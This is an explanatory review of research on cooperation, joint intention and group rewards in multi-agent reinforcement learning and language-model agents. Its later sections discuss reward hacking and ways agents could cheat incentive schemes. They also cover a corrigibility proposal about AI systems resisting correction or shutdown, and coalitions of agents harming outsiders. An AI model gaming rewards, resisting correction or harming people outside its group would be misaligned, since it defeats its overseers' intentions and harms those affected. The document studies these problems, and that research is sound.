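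The reply is convincing for Hi-Lo, but less so where agents are unlikely to find the good plan by chance. *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a hunt in which agents have to attack together and an agent that attacks alone is penalised. Suppose two hunters each receive 2 if both attack, −1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If the partner attacks with probability p, attacking earns 2p − (1 − p) and holding back earns −p, so attacking is better only if p is above 1/4. Hunters that choose at random between attacking and waiting start with p = 1/2 and learn to attack. But if attacking is one of six possible actions, they start with p = 1/6 and learn to leave the prey alone, even though their rewards are identical.

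Researchers call this *relative overgeneralization*. An agent judges an action by its average result with partners who are still acting badly, so it rejects an action that would be excellent with a good partner.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation In Shared-policy Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports another kind of lasting failure, in agents that all shared one neural network. The random exploration that such agents normally use caused cooperation to collapse, even where full cooperation was stable and gave the highest reward. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the combination of a shared network and a limited view of the situation, and they rule out badly aligned rewards and too little training as causes.

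Still, learners can do things that look very much like teamwork. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, the predators were independent learners, each with its own policy. Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024) describes them taking complementary roles, with one chasing the prey while another ambushed it. They learned these roles by trial and error, with a share of the catch as their reward. The first paper's reviewers warned against concluding that such hunting doesn't need more complex cognition, since a network may contain an implicit model of the other hunters even if nobody designed one.

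Agents may not need to share rewards to coordinate, and sharing rewards doesn't guarantee coordination. According to *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), selfish predators coordinated reliably, but predators with shared rewards suffered from free-riding and stopped benefiting from extra members while the group was still small.

Chimpanzees may work in a similar way. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees had to give up some raisins to get bananas together. Usually one set off and the other followed. They did worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other, and they never signalled before leaving the raisins, although human children often did. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* concludes that chimpanzees hunt monkeys as separate individuals, each with its own goal, whereas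 early humans began to forage as joint agents. Researchers still disagree about how much the idea of a joint agent adds to the explanation. *Cooperation, Cognition and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* (2025) uses group hunting to work out what an account based on joint agency would have to show.

Coordinated behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents have a sense of "we". The difference between sharing a reward and acting as a group should be easier to see when agents cannot practise together for long, or when they must choose among several equally good plans.

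### Imagining a joint agent

Team reasoning alone does not settle a choice between equally good plans. If Hi-Lo had two High options, red and blue, and players earned 2 only if they picked the same colour, a team would know to avoid Low but not which colour to pick. Hunters face this problem whenever there are several similar prey, because they have to choose the same one and stay with it without talking.

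Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, built a model of this situation called *Imagined We*. They took the idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that people who jointly commit to a goal form a "plural subject" and that none can cancel the commitment alone. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, explains shared intention without a plural subject, as a set of individual plans that fit together and that everyone knows about. In Imagined We, the joint agent exists only in each hunter's imagination, and the hunters may imagine it differently.

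Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, write out the mind of this imagined agent as

P(mind) = P(beliefs) · P(desires) · P(intentions | beliefs, desires)

The beliefs, desires and intentions all belong to "we". Its beliefs include only what the members know publicly, not what one of them has noticed privately. In the hunt, all the hunters can see everything and want to catch prey, so the only uncertainty is which stag "we" intend to chase.

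At each time step, a hunter first picks a stag at random, according to its current beliefs about which one the group is after. It then works out how a single agent controlling all the hunters would chase that stag, and makes its own move in that plan. Finally it looks at what everyone actually did, including itself, and updates its beliefs:

new belief in a stag ∝ old belief × probability of these moves if "we" were chasing that stag

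Suppose a hunter thinks stags A and B are equally likely to be the group's target, and the group then moves in a way that is three times as likely if the target is A. The hunter's probability for A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second such move raises it to 0.9. The hunter is now more likely to chase A, which gives the other hunters evidence for A. Three hunters that start with different targets can therefore converge on one.

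### Imagined We against shared rewards

Tang and colleagues compared this model with one that relied on reward sharing alone. Three hunters chased one, two or four faster stags. All three hunters received 1 point whenever any of them touched a stag. The reward-sharing hunters learned with MADDPG, a method in which each agent acts on its own but is trained using the observations and actions of all the agents.

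The Imagined We hunters used the same method to plan a chase after a single stag, so the two models were identical when there was only one. When there were more, the researchers retrained the reward-sharing hunters for each number of stags, while the Imagined We hunters kept the one-stag plan and inferred which stag to apply it to. Eleven groups of three people also played, without communicating.

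The reward-sharing hunters scored less with two stags than with one, and even less with four. The Imagined We hunters' score did not change significantly. People scored more with four stags than with one or two. People also had the largest share of long touches, which suggest that the hunters had cornered a stag, followed by the Imagined We hunters and then the reward-sharing hunters.

The researchers also measured how far each team concentrated on one target. With two stags, the Imagined We team was the most focused, followed by the human team and then the reward-sharing team. With four stags, the paper reports that the reward-sharing team was the most focused. This contradicts its conclusion that cooperation in such teams broke down, and it is unclear whether the result or the wording is wrong.

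Tang and colleagues also ran a test in which they took recordings of human games and replaced one player with a model. The model touched a more human-like mix of targets when it was an Imagined We hunter. But the recorded players could not react to their new partner, so the test measured imitation more than cooperation.

In a follow-up, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), models and people played together live. People and Imagined We hunters again did well whatever the number or speed of the prey, but reward-sharing hunters did not. Observers rated every member of the successful teams as contributing a lot, even those far from the prey. In mixed teams, performance and people's experience of the team both got worse as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of the people. In one demonstration, two people chased the same prey while the reward-sharing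 hunter chased another. One person then gave up the joint chase, and all three ended up following different prey.

These experiments give good evidence that agents with identical rewards can fail to act together, and that assuming a common target helps. They do not show that agents can acquire this assumption by themselves. The designers programmed the Imagined We hunters to assume that all three should chase the same stag, while the reward-sharing hunters had to discover this, and might have done so with another learning method. The assumption can also hurt performance. Tang and colleagues suggest that people did better with four stags because two of them could deal with one stag while the third went after another, which Imagined We hunters never plan to do.

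Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, raises a more general objection to shared rewards as a model of cooperation. If a designer gives all agents the same reward, they have no reason not to cooperate and only have to work out how to do it well. People who cooperate usually still have interests of their own, such as saving effort. A farmer and a baker would both gain from trading wheat for bread, but either could lose by doing the work if the other broke the agreement.

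Experiments suggest that children are motivated by commitment to a shared task as well as by concern for others' rewards. Zhao cites a study in which children who had received their own prize early kept working until their partner had one too. They helped less often when a partner merely asked for help outside a joint task. Commitment to the shared task would explain this difference, while a fixed weight on the partner's reward would explain only why the children kept working.

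### Understanding a hint

An imagined "we" can also help agents interpret each other. Stacy and colleagues simulated two agents that both earn 8 points if either reaches the right item, and both lose 1 point for every step taken. Only one agent knows which item is right. It can walk to the item, give up, or name one of the item's features, such as its colour.

Suppose one red item is beside the first agent and another is beside the second, and the first agent says "red". If the target were the item beside the first agent, the sensible plan for the pair would be for that agent to get it, so the second agent can infer that the target is the item on its own side.

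With nine items to choose from, Imagined We agents earned 71.5% of what two agents with perfect information would have earned. Agents that considered only what the speaker probably meant by a word earned 3.7%, and agents that considered only who should fetch which item earned 19.4%. All three models used the same shared reward, so the difference came from how the agents reasoned. The test covered only situations where speaking was the best choice, and none of the models learned by reinforcement, so the results are stronger evidence of what joint reasoning can add than of what trained agents lack.

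### Working out who does what

Hunters all do much the same thing, but cooks in a kitchen have to divide the work and sometimes work together on one task. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a method for this called *Bayesian Delegation*, in which an agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning agents to tasks. With two agents and two tasks there are four assignments, since both agents may choose the same task. After each step, the agent raises the probability of assignments that explain what everybody did, then does its part in the most likely one. If that means sharing a task, it works out how a central planner would move all the agents on that task and makes its own move in that plan.

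All agents in the experiment received the same reward and knew the recipe. They differed only in how they decided what to do. The table shows the average number of steps they took to complete a dish, with a limit of 100.

| Method | How an agent chooses its task | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Favours quick assignments at first, then learns from behaviour | 35.3 | 34.5 |
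| Fixed Beliefs | Favours quick assignments, ignores behaviour | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Has no preference at first, then learns from behaviour | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never shares a task with another agent | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Takes the task it can finish soonest, ignores others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Agents using Bayesian Delegation needed roughly half as much time as greedy agents, although both had the same reward. Compared with Fixed Beliefs, watching the other agents saved only about two steps with two agents, but about seven with three. With two agents, most of the benefit came from starting with sensible expectations, which they can share without observing each other. Agents that never shared a task did badly because some kitchens required cooperation, for instance when one cook could reach the tomatoes but only the other could reach the knife.

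### Learning what "we" intend

A designer had listed the goals and tasks of the agents in these models. Liu and colleagues wanted agents to learn joint intentions for themselves. Their method first divides the agents into teams. The agent that can see the most other agents becomes a commander, and those it sees join its team. The method repeats this with the remaining agents until each has a team.

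A high-level policy then picks a joint intention z for each team, based on what the commander sees, and a low-level policy tells each member how to act on it. At first z is just an arbitrary code. To give it a meaning, training maximises the mutual information between z and the next state of the team's surroundings, given the present state o:

I(z; o_next | o)

This quantity is high when different intentions lead to noticeably different changes. One value of z might come to mean that the whole team attacks, and another that it retreats. A hunter that receives the first value can expect the others to attack too, which removes the cause of relative overgeneralization. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones in StarCraft and in large simulated battles, including when team sizes varied.

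These agents act on a common intention, but their membership of a group is shallow. The method forms new teams at every time step according to who can see whom. The commander's view determines the intention for everyone, so no agent has to work out what "we" want.

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studied autotelic agents, which pick their own goal at the start of each episode and reward themselves for achieving it. Two agents shared a room with six landmarks. One agent could achieve six of the goals alone by reaching a landmark, and the other 15 required the pair to reach two landmarks. If both agents choose at random from the 21 goals, they choose the same cooperative goal only about 3% of the time, and they often choose goals that they cannot both achieve.

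The researchers varied how often both agents received the same goal in training. They call this frequency *goal alignment* and use it as a measure of shared intention. In the final test, both agents always had the same goal.

| Training | Average reward in the test | How often an agent went to its usual landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Independent goals | 0.828 | 72% |
| Same goal half the time | 0.913 | 81% |
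| Same goal every time | 0.917 | 92% |

Agents with aligned goals also divided the work more consistently, and each usually kept to one of the two landmarks. Telling agents each other's goals did not help much. These agents learned to recognise hopeless combinations of goals but still spent much of their training on them.

The agents could also learn to align their goals. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader picked a goal and sent a message, and the other agent picked its own goal in response. The messages had no meaning at first. Each agent kept a table of the reward it had earned with each pairing of goal and message, and used it both to choose messages and to interpret them. The agents earned a test reward of 0.914 this way, almost as high as when they always shared a goal.

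Each agent was maximising only its own reward, for a goal that the other agent might not share. Self-interested agents can therefore align their goals without either of them thinking as "we". For example, when cooperative goals gave four times as much reward as individual ones, a follower sometimes responded to a leader's individual goal by choosing a cooperative goal that included it. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate is going to buy pasta and deciding to buy the sauce. The follower gets the larger reward by predicting what the leader will do to reach its own goal.

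### A human and an AI as one "we"

*Collective Identity*, a 2023 proposal connected with the research programme AI Safety Camp, applies the idea of "we" to an AI system and the people it works for. It begins with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his troop. He may be an altruist who values his comrades' lives and concludes that he has to die for them. Or his act may be better explained at the level of the troop, which protects itself by giving up one of its members, even though the decision takes place in his brain.

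Both explanations predict the same act here, but their predictions can differ if two soldiers are close to the grenade. Two altruists would agree that exactly one of them should jump, but neither can work out what the other will do just from their concern for the troop. Players of Hi-Lo have the same problem. Soldiers who think as a troop can follow whichever plan is best for the troop, such as having the nearer one jump.

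The proposal is about *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI system does not resist when people correct it or shut it down. The usual worry is that a system with its own values will resist if they differ from ours. *Collective Identity* suggests training a system that has no separate identity to attach such values to. This system would understand its behaviour as coming from a larger unit of a human and an AI, in which the AI extends what the human can do.

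The mechanism would be the system's model of itself. A language model learns to predict text. Once it is in use, its own output becomes part of what it observes, so it also needs some way to predict itself, however crude. The self-model it develops depends on what explains the training data well and on which explanations training favours, such as simple ones. Because the system acts by producing what it predicts, its self-model affects its behaviour. If it models itself as a partner in a single human-AI unit, it should in theory act like such a partner.

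The proposal argues from unusual human cases that identity need not correspond to a single brain. People with dissociative identity disorder may have several identities. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected still think of themselves as one person. Some soldiers and suicide bombers may feel so at one with their group that they will die for it, although, according to a footnote, there has been little research on this last claim. These cases make a shared identity conceivable, but they don't show how to train one.

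*Collective Identity* offers no training method, but it is more specific about what to avoid. Developers train chat assistants on conversations in which the assistant refuses some requests. This teaches the underlying model that the assistant is a separate character with its own preferences, and the proposal warns that the model may also learn to resist people in more dangerous ways. The proposal grants that developers have good reasons for these refusals. But an AI that is purely an extension of its user would presumably also help a user who wants to spread hate speech.

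One reader suggested training a language model by having it and a human take turns writing, say, a strategy for a start-up, with a reward model scoring the result as the work of a single author. The same reader felt that multi-agent reinforcement learning already produces something like a collective identity. The hunting experiments give reason to doubt both ideas, because agents that share a reward, such as this joint score, may still each pursue their own plan. The model might learn to see itself as part of a pair, or it might learn to treat the human as a useful but unpredictable part of its environment, as the independently trained predators treated each other.

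That reader also noted that collective action does not require a collective self-model. An ant colony behaves as a unit, but the ants probably have no model of the colony and just follow their routines. Evidence from swarms therefore may not apply to systems that can represent the group they belong to. The reader did expect powerful AI systems to develop such self-models, and was cautioning against relying on this evidence more than objecting to the aim. Conversely, a system that describes itself as part of a "we" does not necessarily act as part of one.

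Another critic argued that the proposal would work only if the problem were to align one human with one AI. People disagree with each other, often badly, and AI systems that faithfully extended each of them would give all sides more power to pursue their conflicts. One reply was to distinguish AI that kills people against the wishes of those who deployed it from people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The proposal is mainly about the first problem, and the reply's writer saw no need to solve the second beforehand. Another reply was that the project had started with one human and one AI because this seemed easier to think about, though that assumption might be wrong.

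The critic still objected, because the proposal also mentions identities based on whole societies. People belong to families, companies and countries at the same time, and these groups want different things. An AI that identifies with a group needs a way to decide which group counts, and the critic thought this would require a scientific theory of ethics. The reply was that if alignment depended on solving ethics, we should give up on alignment and work together to avoid building such systems.

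Which group counts can be unclear even without any disagreement about ethics. In Cleanup with three teams of two, an agent's answer to "what should we do?" depends on whether "we" means all six agents or just its own team. The six agents need two cleaners between them, but each team does best when the other teams clean the river.

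## Why is a reward for the group hard to design?

Even when it is clear which agents belong to the group, a designer must still turn the group's interests into a number that each agent can learn from. Some difficulties arise whether the designer shares rewards among agents, penalises inequality or rewards agents for fulfilling a role.

### Telling one's own work from teammates' luck

Suppose n agents split all their rewards equally, and each agent's earnings vary from one episode to the next by a typical amount σ, independently of the others'. An agent's own ups and downs then change its share by about σ/n. Those of its n − 1 teammates partly cancel out, so together they change its share by about σ·√(n − 1)/n. The ratio of the two tells us how far an agent's own contribution stands out from the noise:

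(σ/n) ÷ (σ·√(n − 1)/n) = 1/√(n − 1)

| Team size | How far one's own contribution stands out | Episodes needed, compared with a team of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | the same |
| 6 | 0.45 | 5 times as many |
| 30 | 0.19 | 29 times as many |

The last column follows because averaging over k episodes reduces noise by a factor of √k. Multiplying everyone's reward by n would not help, since it would amplify the noise as much as the signal. If teammates tend to have good and bad episodes together, the noise is greater than the table shows.

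*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that led to more reward. In a team of N agents, roughly one part of the variance in each agent's adjustments comes from its own exploration, and N − 1 parts come from the other agents' actions. Larger teams therefore need larger batches of experience to keep the error constant.

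Sharing rewards with teammates can help an agent learn, but it can also obscure which actions earned the reward. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied both effects in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. In their first example, visiting one place gives no reward but makes a reward r available at a second place until an agent collects it. A lone agent may never learn to visit the first place. In a team of n agents that share rewards equally, an agent at the first place receives r/n if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, which gives it a reason to return. Having more teammates makes this more likely, but it also means that the agent receives rewards when it has done nothing useful. Radke and colleagues prove that, as the team grows, its average reward carries less and less information about what any agent did.

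In a version with two extra places that have no use, a lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward, while a pair earned 67%. Adding more agents brought little further improvement. Agents in larger teams visited the switch too often, and they learned similar values for all their actions, so they could hardly tell which ones led to reward.

In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most per agent, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river without producing many more apples. In Neural MMO, a large simulated world where agents need both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

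The rewards in these last two games are weaker evidence of a learning problem than the duplicated cleaning is. Each game contained only one team, so a larger team also meant more agents in the game, and six agents sharing one orchard would each earn less than four would, even if they learned perfectly. The 2022 experiments are also better evidence, because Radke and colleagues kept the population at six and smaller teams still did better.

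One remedy is to reward each agent for its *marginal contribution*, an estimate of how much worse the team would have done without it. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests this on teams of language models. Before training, the estimate had 0.41 times as much noise as a shared reward in teams of three, 0.15 times as much in teams of six and 0.09 times as much in teams of nine. The experimenters then trained teams of nine that included identical copies of one agent, each learning from a different signal. The copy rewarded for its marginal contribution did better than the copy given the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a different low-noise signal brought no improvement. This fits the calculation above, in which noise from teammates only becomes serious as the team grows.

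*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers another remedy, which is to exclude the rewards of agents that an agent cannot affect from its learning signal. This removes noise without losing information, but it would help little in Cleanup, where an agent that cleans the river affects everyone who picks apples. Neither remedy is always necessary, since groups of language models have sometimes learned well from a single undivided reward.

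### Contributions that nobody sees

Even with very few agents, the connection between a helpful act and its reward can be too weak to learn from. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a small game to isolate this problem. Two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 if both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it so the other can find it.

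An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, so the agents' interests do not conflict. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet. Malenfant and Richards therefore call dropping the key a *hidden gift*. The giver also gets no reward for dropping the key unless its partner has already learned to pick it up and open a door.

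Agents trained with each of nine learning methods ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random, though the methods failed in different ways.

- In VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, which train agents through a joint estimate of the team's value, agents stopped dropping the key altogether. They also largely stopped opening their own doors.
- With COMA, which judges an action by comparing it with what else the agent could have done, agents occasionally dropped the key but did not achieve the joint reward.
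- With MAPPO and SAF, agents learned to open their own doors and then hardly ever dropped the key. With IPPO, one agent dropped it more often as the other dropped it less.
- Plain policy gradient agents, the simplest of the nine, sometimes succeeded but still did worse than chance.

Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. But the plain policy gradient agents did much better than chance when told their own last action. All the agents had some memory, so knowing their last action let them connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier. The more elaborate methods still failed. The cause is unclear, but Malenfant and Richards suspect that limiting how far a policy can change in one update may hinder MAPPO and similar methods.

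The successful agents were unreliable, partly because the value of dropping the key depends on a partner that is still learning. In the 2026 published version, Malenfant and Richards derive a correction for this. The simplest form, *self-correction*, separates the joint reward from the individual ones and computes the policy change that would earn the agent more of the joint reward. It scales this change by how likely the agent was to take its final action, then adds it to the ordinary update. Agents with self-correction succeeded more consistently than agents without it. LOLA, an older method in which an agent accounts for its partner's learning, had a similar typical success rate but was less stable.

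The mathematical case for self-correction is rather loose, because it lets an agent use its own policy in place of its partner's, but the measured improvement is more convincing. The correction also requires the designer to specify which part of the reward is joint, and the main experiments had only two agents. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a common reward can fail even when cooperation requires no sacrifice. Agents in a large orchard have much the same problem when the river is out of sight, because they cannot see why the apples keep growing.

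### When rewards change size

A group reward that works for a task may stop working if the task's payoffs grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, which looks at schemes where agents reward or penalise each other. One such scheme, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed size x. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the better choice only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With b = 2 and c = 1, these are 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but the token has to be at least 10.

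Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences in reward instead of tokens. It has three steps.

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it just earned.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that amount.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

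Suppose one player keeps defecting and earns 2, while its cooperating partner earns −1. The partner responds with the difference between their payoffs, −1 − 2 = −3. This is added to the defector's payoff, giving 2 − 3 = −1, and subtracted from the partner's, giving −1 + 3 = 2, so the two swap payoffs. If both players choose the same action, the difference is 0 and their payoffs stay the same. The table compares the two schemes.

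| Player's move, partner's move | Payoff | With a token of 1 | With a token of 1, payoffs × 10 | With DRIVE | With DRIVE, payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 1 | 19 | −1 | −10 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 0 | −9 | 2 | 20 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger payoffs and the old token, a player does better by defecting, no matter what its partner does. DRIVE makes cooperating the better choice at either payoff scale.

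Many learning programs already rescale rewards to a standard size during training. Altmann and colleagues point out that this makes learning steadier but doesn't change the dilemma, so selfish agents still learn to defect. Rescaling also doesn't restore the balance between the task's rewards and a token of fixed size.

DRIVE was tested in the prisoner's dilemma, in a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and in a harvesting game with twelve. When the rewards changed during training, they grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, rose in steps, or swung up and down. DRIVE kept agents cooperating under the first three changes. When the rewards swung up and down, cooperation dipped whenever they came close to zero, but it recovered afterwards. With constant rewards, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in most games, but it coped with only one of the changes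 in one game.

The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative. Altmann and colleagues gave the guilt penalty a weight of 0.05, the value that suited Cleanup. With that weight, a guilty defector in their prisoner's dilemma loses only 0.15 points. Removing the incentive to defect would take a loss of 1 point, which requires a weight of 1/3. Because the penalty grows in proportion to the rewards, 0.05 is too small at any reward scale, so changes in the rewards do not explain the failure.

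Other group rewards differ in the same way. Shared rewards grow with the task's rewards, but a fixed payment for acting as a river cleaner does not. In the earlier example, a payment above 0.08 was enough to send a cleaner to a dirty river, but it would have to be above 0.8 if apples were worth 10 each. Reward sharing becomes a problem only if some members' rewards change and others' don't, because the team average then mostly follows the members with the largest rewards.

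DRIVE has its own weakness when agents divide the work. A picker that earns 1 near a cleaner with an average of 0 would give up the whole 1, so it would have no reason to pick apples while the cleaner was nearby. The formula penalises a useful specialist in the same way as an exploiter. Altmann and colleagues did not test DRIVE in Cleanup. The formula also treats every neighbour alike, so although it can keep incentives in proportion, it cannot favour members of a group.

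### Reading a group's rewards from its behaviour

A designer who doesn't know what the members of a group want could try to infer it from their behavior, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed that the designer has to observe each agent in more than one group to do this.

Observing an agent in only one group is not enough to identify its rewards, because a false account of them can predict its behaviour exactly. For example, suppose an agent can either clean a dirty river or pick apples, after which the game ends. With its usual partner, the river ends up clean 90% of the time if the agent cleans, and never if it picks. An observer could wrongly believe that the agent gets an extra 9 points for cleaning and loses 10 if the river ends up clean. If the agent cleans, these average 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and if it picks, neither applies, so it would behave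 just as it does without them.

If the agent has a less helpful partner, with whom the river ends up clean only half the time, the imaginary rewards come to 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4. If these rewards were real, the agent would be keener to clean than before, so the observer can reject them once it sees that the agent isn't. A new partner also helps the observer tell whether an agent is rewarded for cleaning or for benefiting its partner. An agent that cleans to benefit a partner who values apples has less reason to clean for one who doesn't, while an agent rewarded for the act of cleaning will carry on.

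Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that two groups can be enough to recover every agent's concern for others exactly, if an agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two groups. The proof assumes that agents mostly choose their better actions and have settled into a stable pattern, and that the observer knows their policies exactly. In practice, it is hard to check whether two groups differ enough.

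Their experiments therefore used an approximate method, on random games with three players and 512 states. An error of 1 means an estimate is no better than guessing. The error in estimating agents' concern for others was 0.35 with one group and 0.02 with the same amount of data from four groups. A second method was already fairly accurate with one group, with an error of 0.06, but worked less well on four-player games. Observing several groups clearly helps, but how much depends on the method.

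In another test, three simulated cooks worked in pairs, and all were selfish or slightly hostile to each other. The researchers inferred each cook's rewards from its behavior and built an artificial partner that could give those rewards any chosen weight. When they used data from all three pairs, the partner was almost as helpful as one given the true rewards. An existing method, MAMQL, learned from only one pair. Making its partner more altruistic did not help the simulated cook that stood in for the human, and sometimes harmed it. An agent can give plenty of weight to other members of its group and still harm them if it is wrong about what they want.

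### Earning the reward without helping the group

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, an agent might clean needlessly to earn an identity reward. A penalty for inequality has a similar loophole, since agents can avoid it by all being equally poor.

Rewards based on a team's average become risky when agents can choose their teams. Suppose a team has two pickers who earn 6 each and a cleaner who earns nothing. The average is 4, and if the pickers expel the cleaner it rises to 6, at least until the river gets dirty. Rewarding each member with the team's total would remove this incentive but create another, because agents would gain by recruiting anyone who earns anything, however badly the enlarged team worked together. Both arguments rest on arithmetic, and the experiments on reward sharing used fixed teams, so they leave open whether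 learning agents would learn to exploit these incentives.

DRIVE also gives agents a way to cheat. A defector that never announces its earnings receives no replies, so it keeps its 2 points and leaves its partner with −1. Altmann and colleagues accept that it may escape the penalty for a time, but they expect it to gain no stable advantage because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. In a two-player game, however, their payoff table shows it escaping the penalty completely. They also acknowledge that false replies could penalise an innocent agent. A single false reply could be enough, because an agent adds only the lowest reply it receives. These problems have so far been analysed only on paper, since the program made all agents in the main experiments follow the rules. Altmann and colleagues suggest random audits as one possible defence but leave their design to future work.

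### Outsiders whom the reward leaves out

A team reward can work as intended and still harm everyone outside the team. If the reward gives no weight to outsiders, an agent gains from any act that brings its team one apple, even if outsiders lose a hundred. In Gathering, where players can remove each other with a beam, two agents that share rewards have less reason to fire at each other. They still have a reason to remove a third player, and both benefit from the apples this frees up, whichever of them fires.

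The evidence that a team reward leads agents to harm outsiders is indirect. The teams of Radke and colleagues defected on outsiders when cooperation was worth little, but this only withheld a benefit, and they stopped when cooperation became more valuable. Baker's Oasis game provides closer evidence, because in some runs two agents apparently kept a third away from the food. But each agent received only its own reward during the test, so the result shows that a coalition can harm an outsider, not that a team reward causes the harm.

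The obvious remedy is to give outsiders some weight in each agent's reward, and the credo formula of Radke and colleagues lets us calculate how much this protects them. Suppose there are six agents in three teams of two, and one agent can gain an apple by making an outsider lose several. With weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on its team, the agent takes the apple however much the outsider loses. With 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on its team and 0.2 on the whole population, it refrains only if the outsider would lose more than 16 apples. That threshold falls to 2.5 apples with 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the population, and to 1 with all the weight on the population.

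Giving everyone's rewards a small weight prevents only the worst harms, while a large weight brings back the noisy reward signal of a large team. A separate penalty for harming outsiders might avoid this trade-off, but the designer would have to define harm and scale the penalty to the task's rewards. Neither approach protects anyone whose losses the designer does not measure.

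## Do language-model agents favour a group because they identify with it?

A trial-and-error learner starts with no preference for its team and can acquire one only through its rewards. An agent built on a large language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about loyalty and rivalry. It reads a description of its situation, called a prompt, and writes its next action. If the prompt assigns it to the Blue group, it may favour other Blue agents without any training in the game or reward for doing so. Several researchers have compared this to the favouritism that people show in minimal group experiments. A large experiment from October 2026 supports another explanation, that the agents copy what they have seen their group do.

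### What a label can do by itself

Language models show this bias even in real conversations. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that models' sentences about an in-group were 80% more likely to be positive, and those about an out-group 57% more likely to be negative. The people in these conversations had similar biases.

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) tested whether group labels also affect choices. A model might have to choose between 400 points for itself and 200 for another player, or 200 for itself and 600 for the other. The prompt told it whether the two players had, for example, drawn the same colour from an envelope or liked the same painter. Of eight models, only GPT-4 and the larger LLaMA 3 responded strongly. When the other player belonged to their own group, they gave less weight to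 their own points and more to the two players' combined points. The weight on the combined points rose by 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for LLaMA 3, on a scale where 1 means that the combined points decide every choice.

Labels can also have effects that build up over time. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran 500-turn simulations in which 20 agents, labelled Kappa or Tilon, complimented, criticised or cooperated with randomly chosen partners. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1, and the agents saw their scores in later prompts. When the labels were hidden, agents trusted both groups equally. When the labels were visible, agents in all six models tested came to trust their own group more than the other, by 0.014 to 0.100. All trust scores started at 0.5, so only the labels can have started the bias, but the scores then fed back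 into the agents' choices. Lee's design doesn't show how much of the bias came from the labels and how much from the scores.

When Lee also rationed cooperation, the average bias was lower in every model, though only slightly in two. Lee had expected scarcity to increase the rivalry, as it often does in people. When labels were visible, the agents' written reasoning mentioned the groups in 7% to 31% of turns, so they usually did not cite group membership as a reason.

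A group label can affect which answer a model accepts as correct. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, 16.4% when the others were all in the model's own colour group, and 4.2% when they were all in the opposing one. In 1990, Abrams and colleagues found a much larger effect in people, with rates of 32%, 58% and 8%. Most of the label's effect on the models disappeared when they reasoned step by step before answering, with rates of 6.7%, 8.0% and 4.8%.

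These labels can affect cooperation even when all the agents have the same goal. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies games in which a team succeeds or fails together, and reports that naming each agent's model family in the prompt harms cooperation. The experimenters also used false names to separate the effect of the label from differences in how the models write.

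However, the effect depends on details that should be irrelevant. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), one model modestly favoured its group when dividing resources, but in one condition it refused to divide them in 24% of trials. It refused in about 2% when the prompt gave it either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality.

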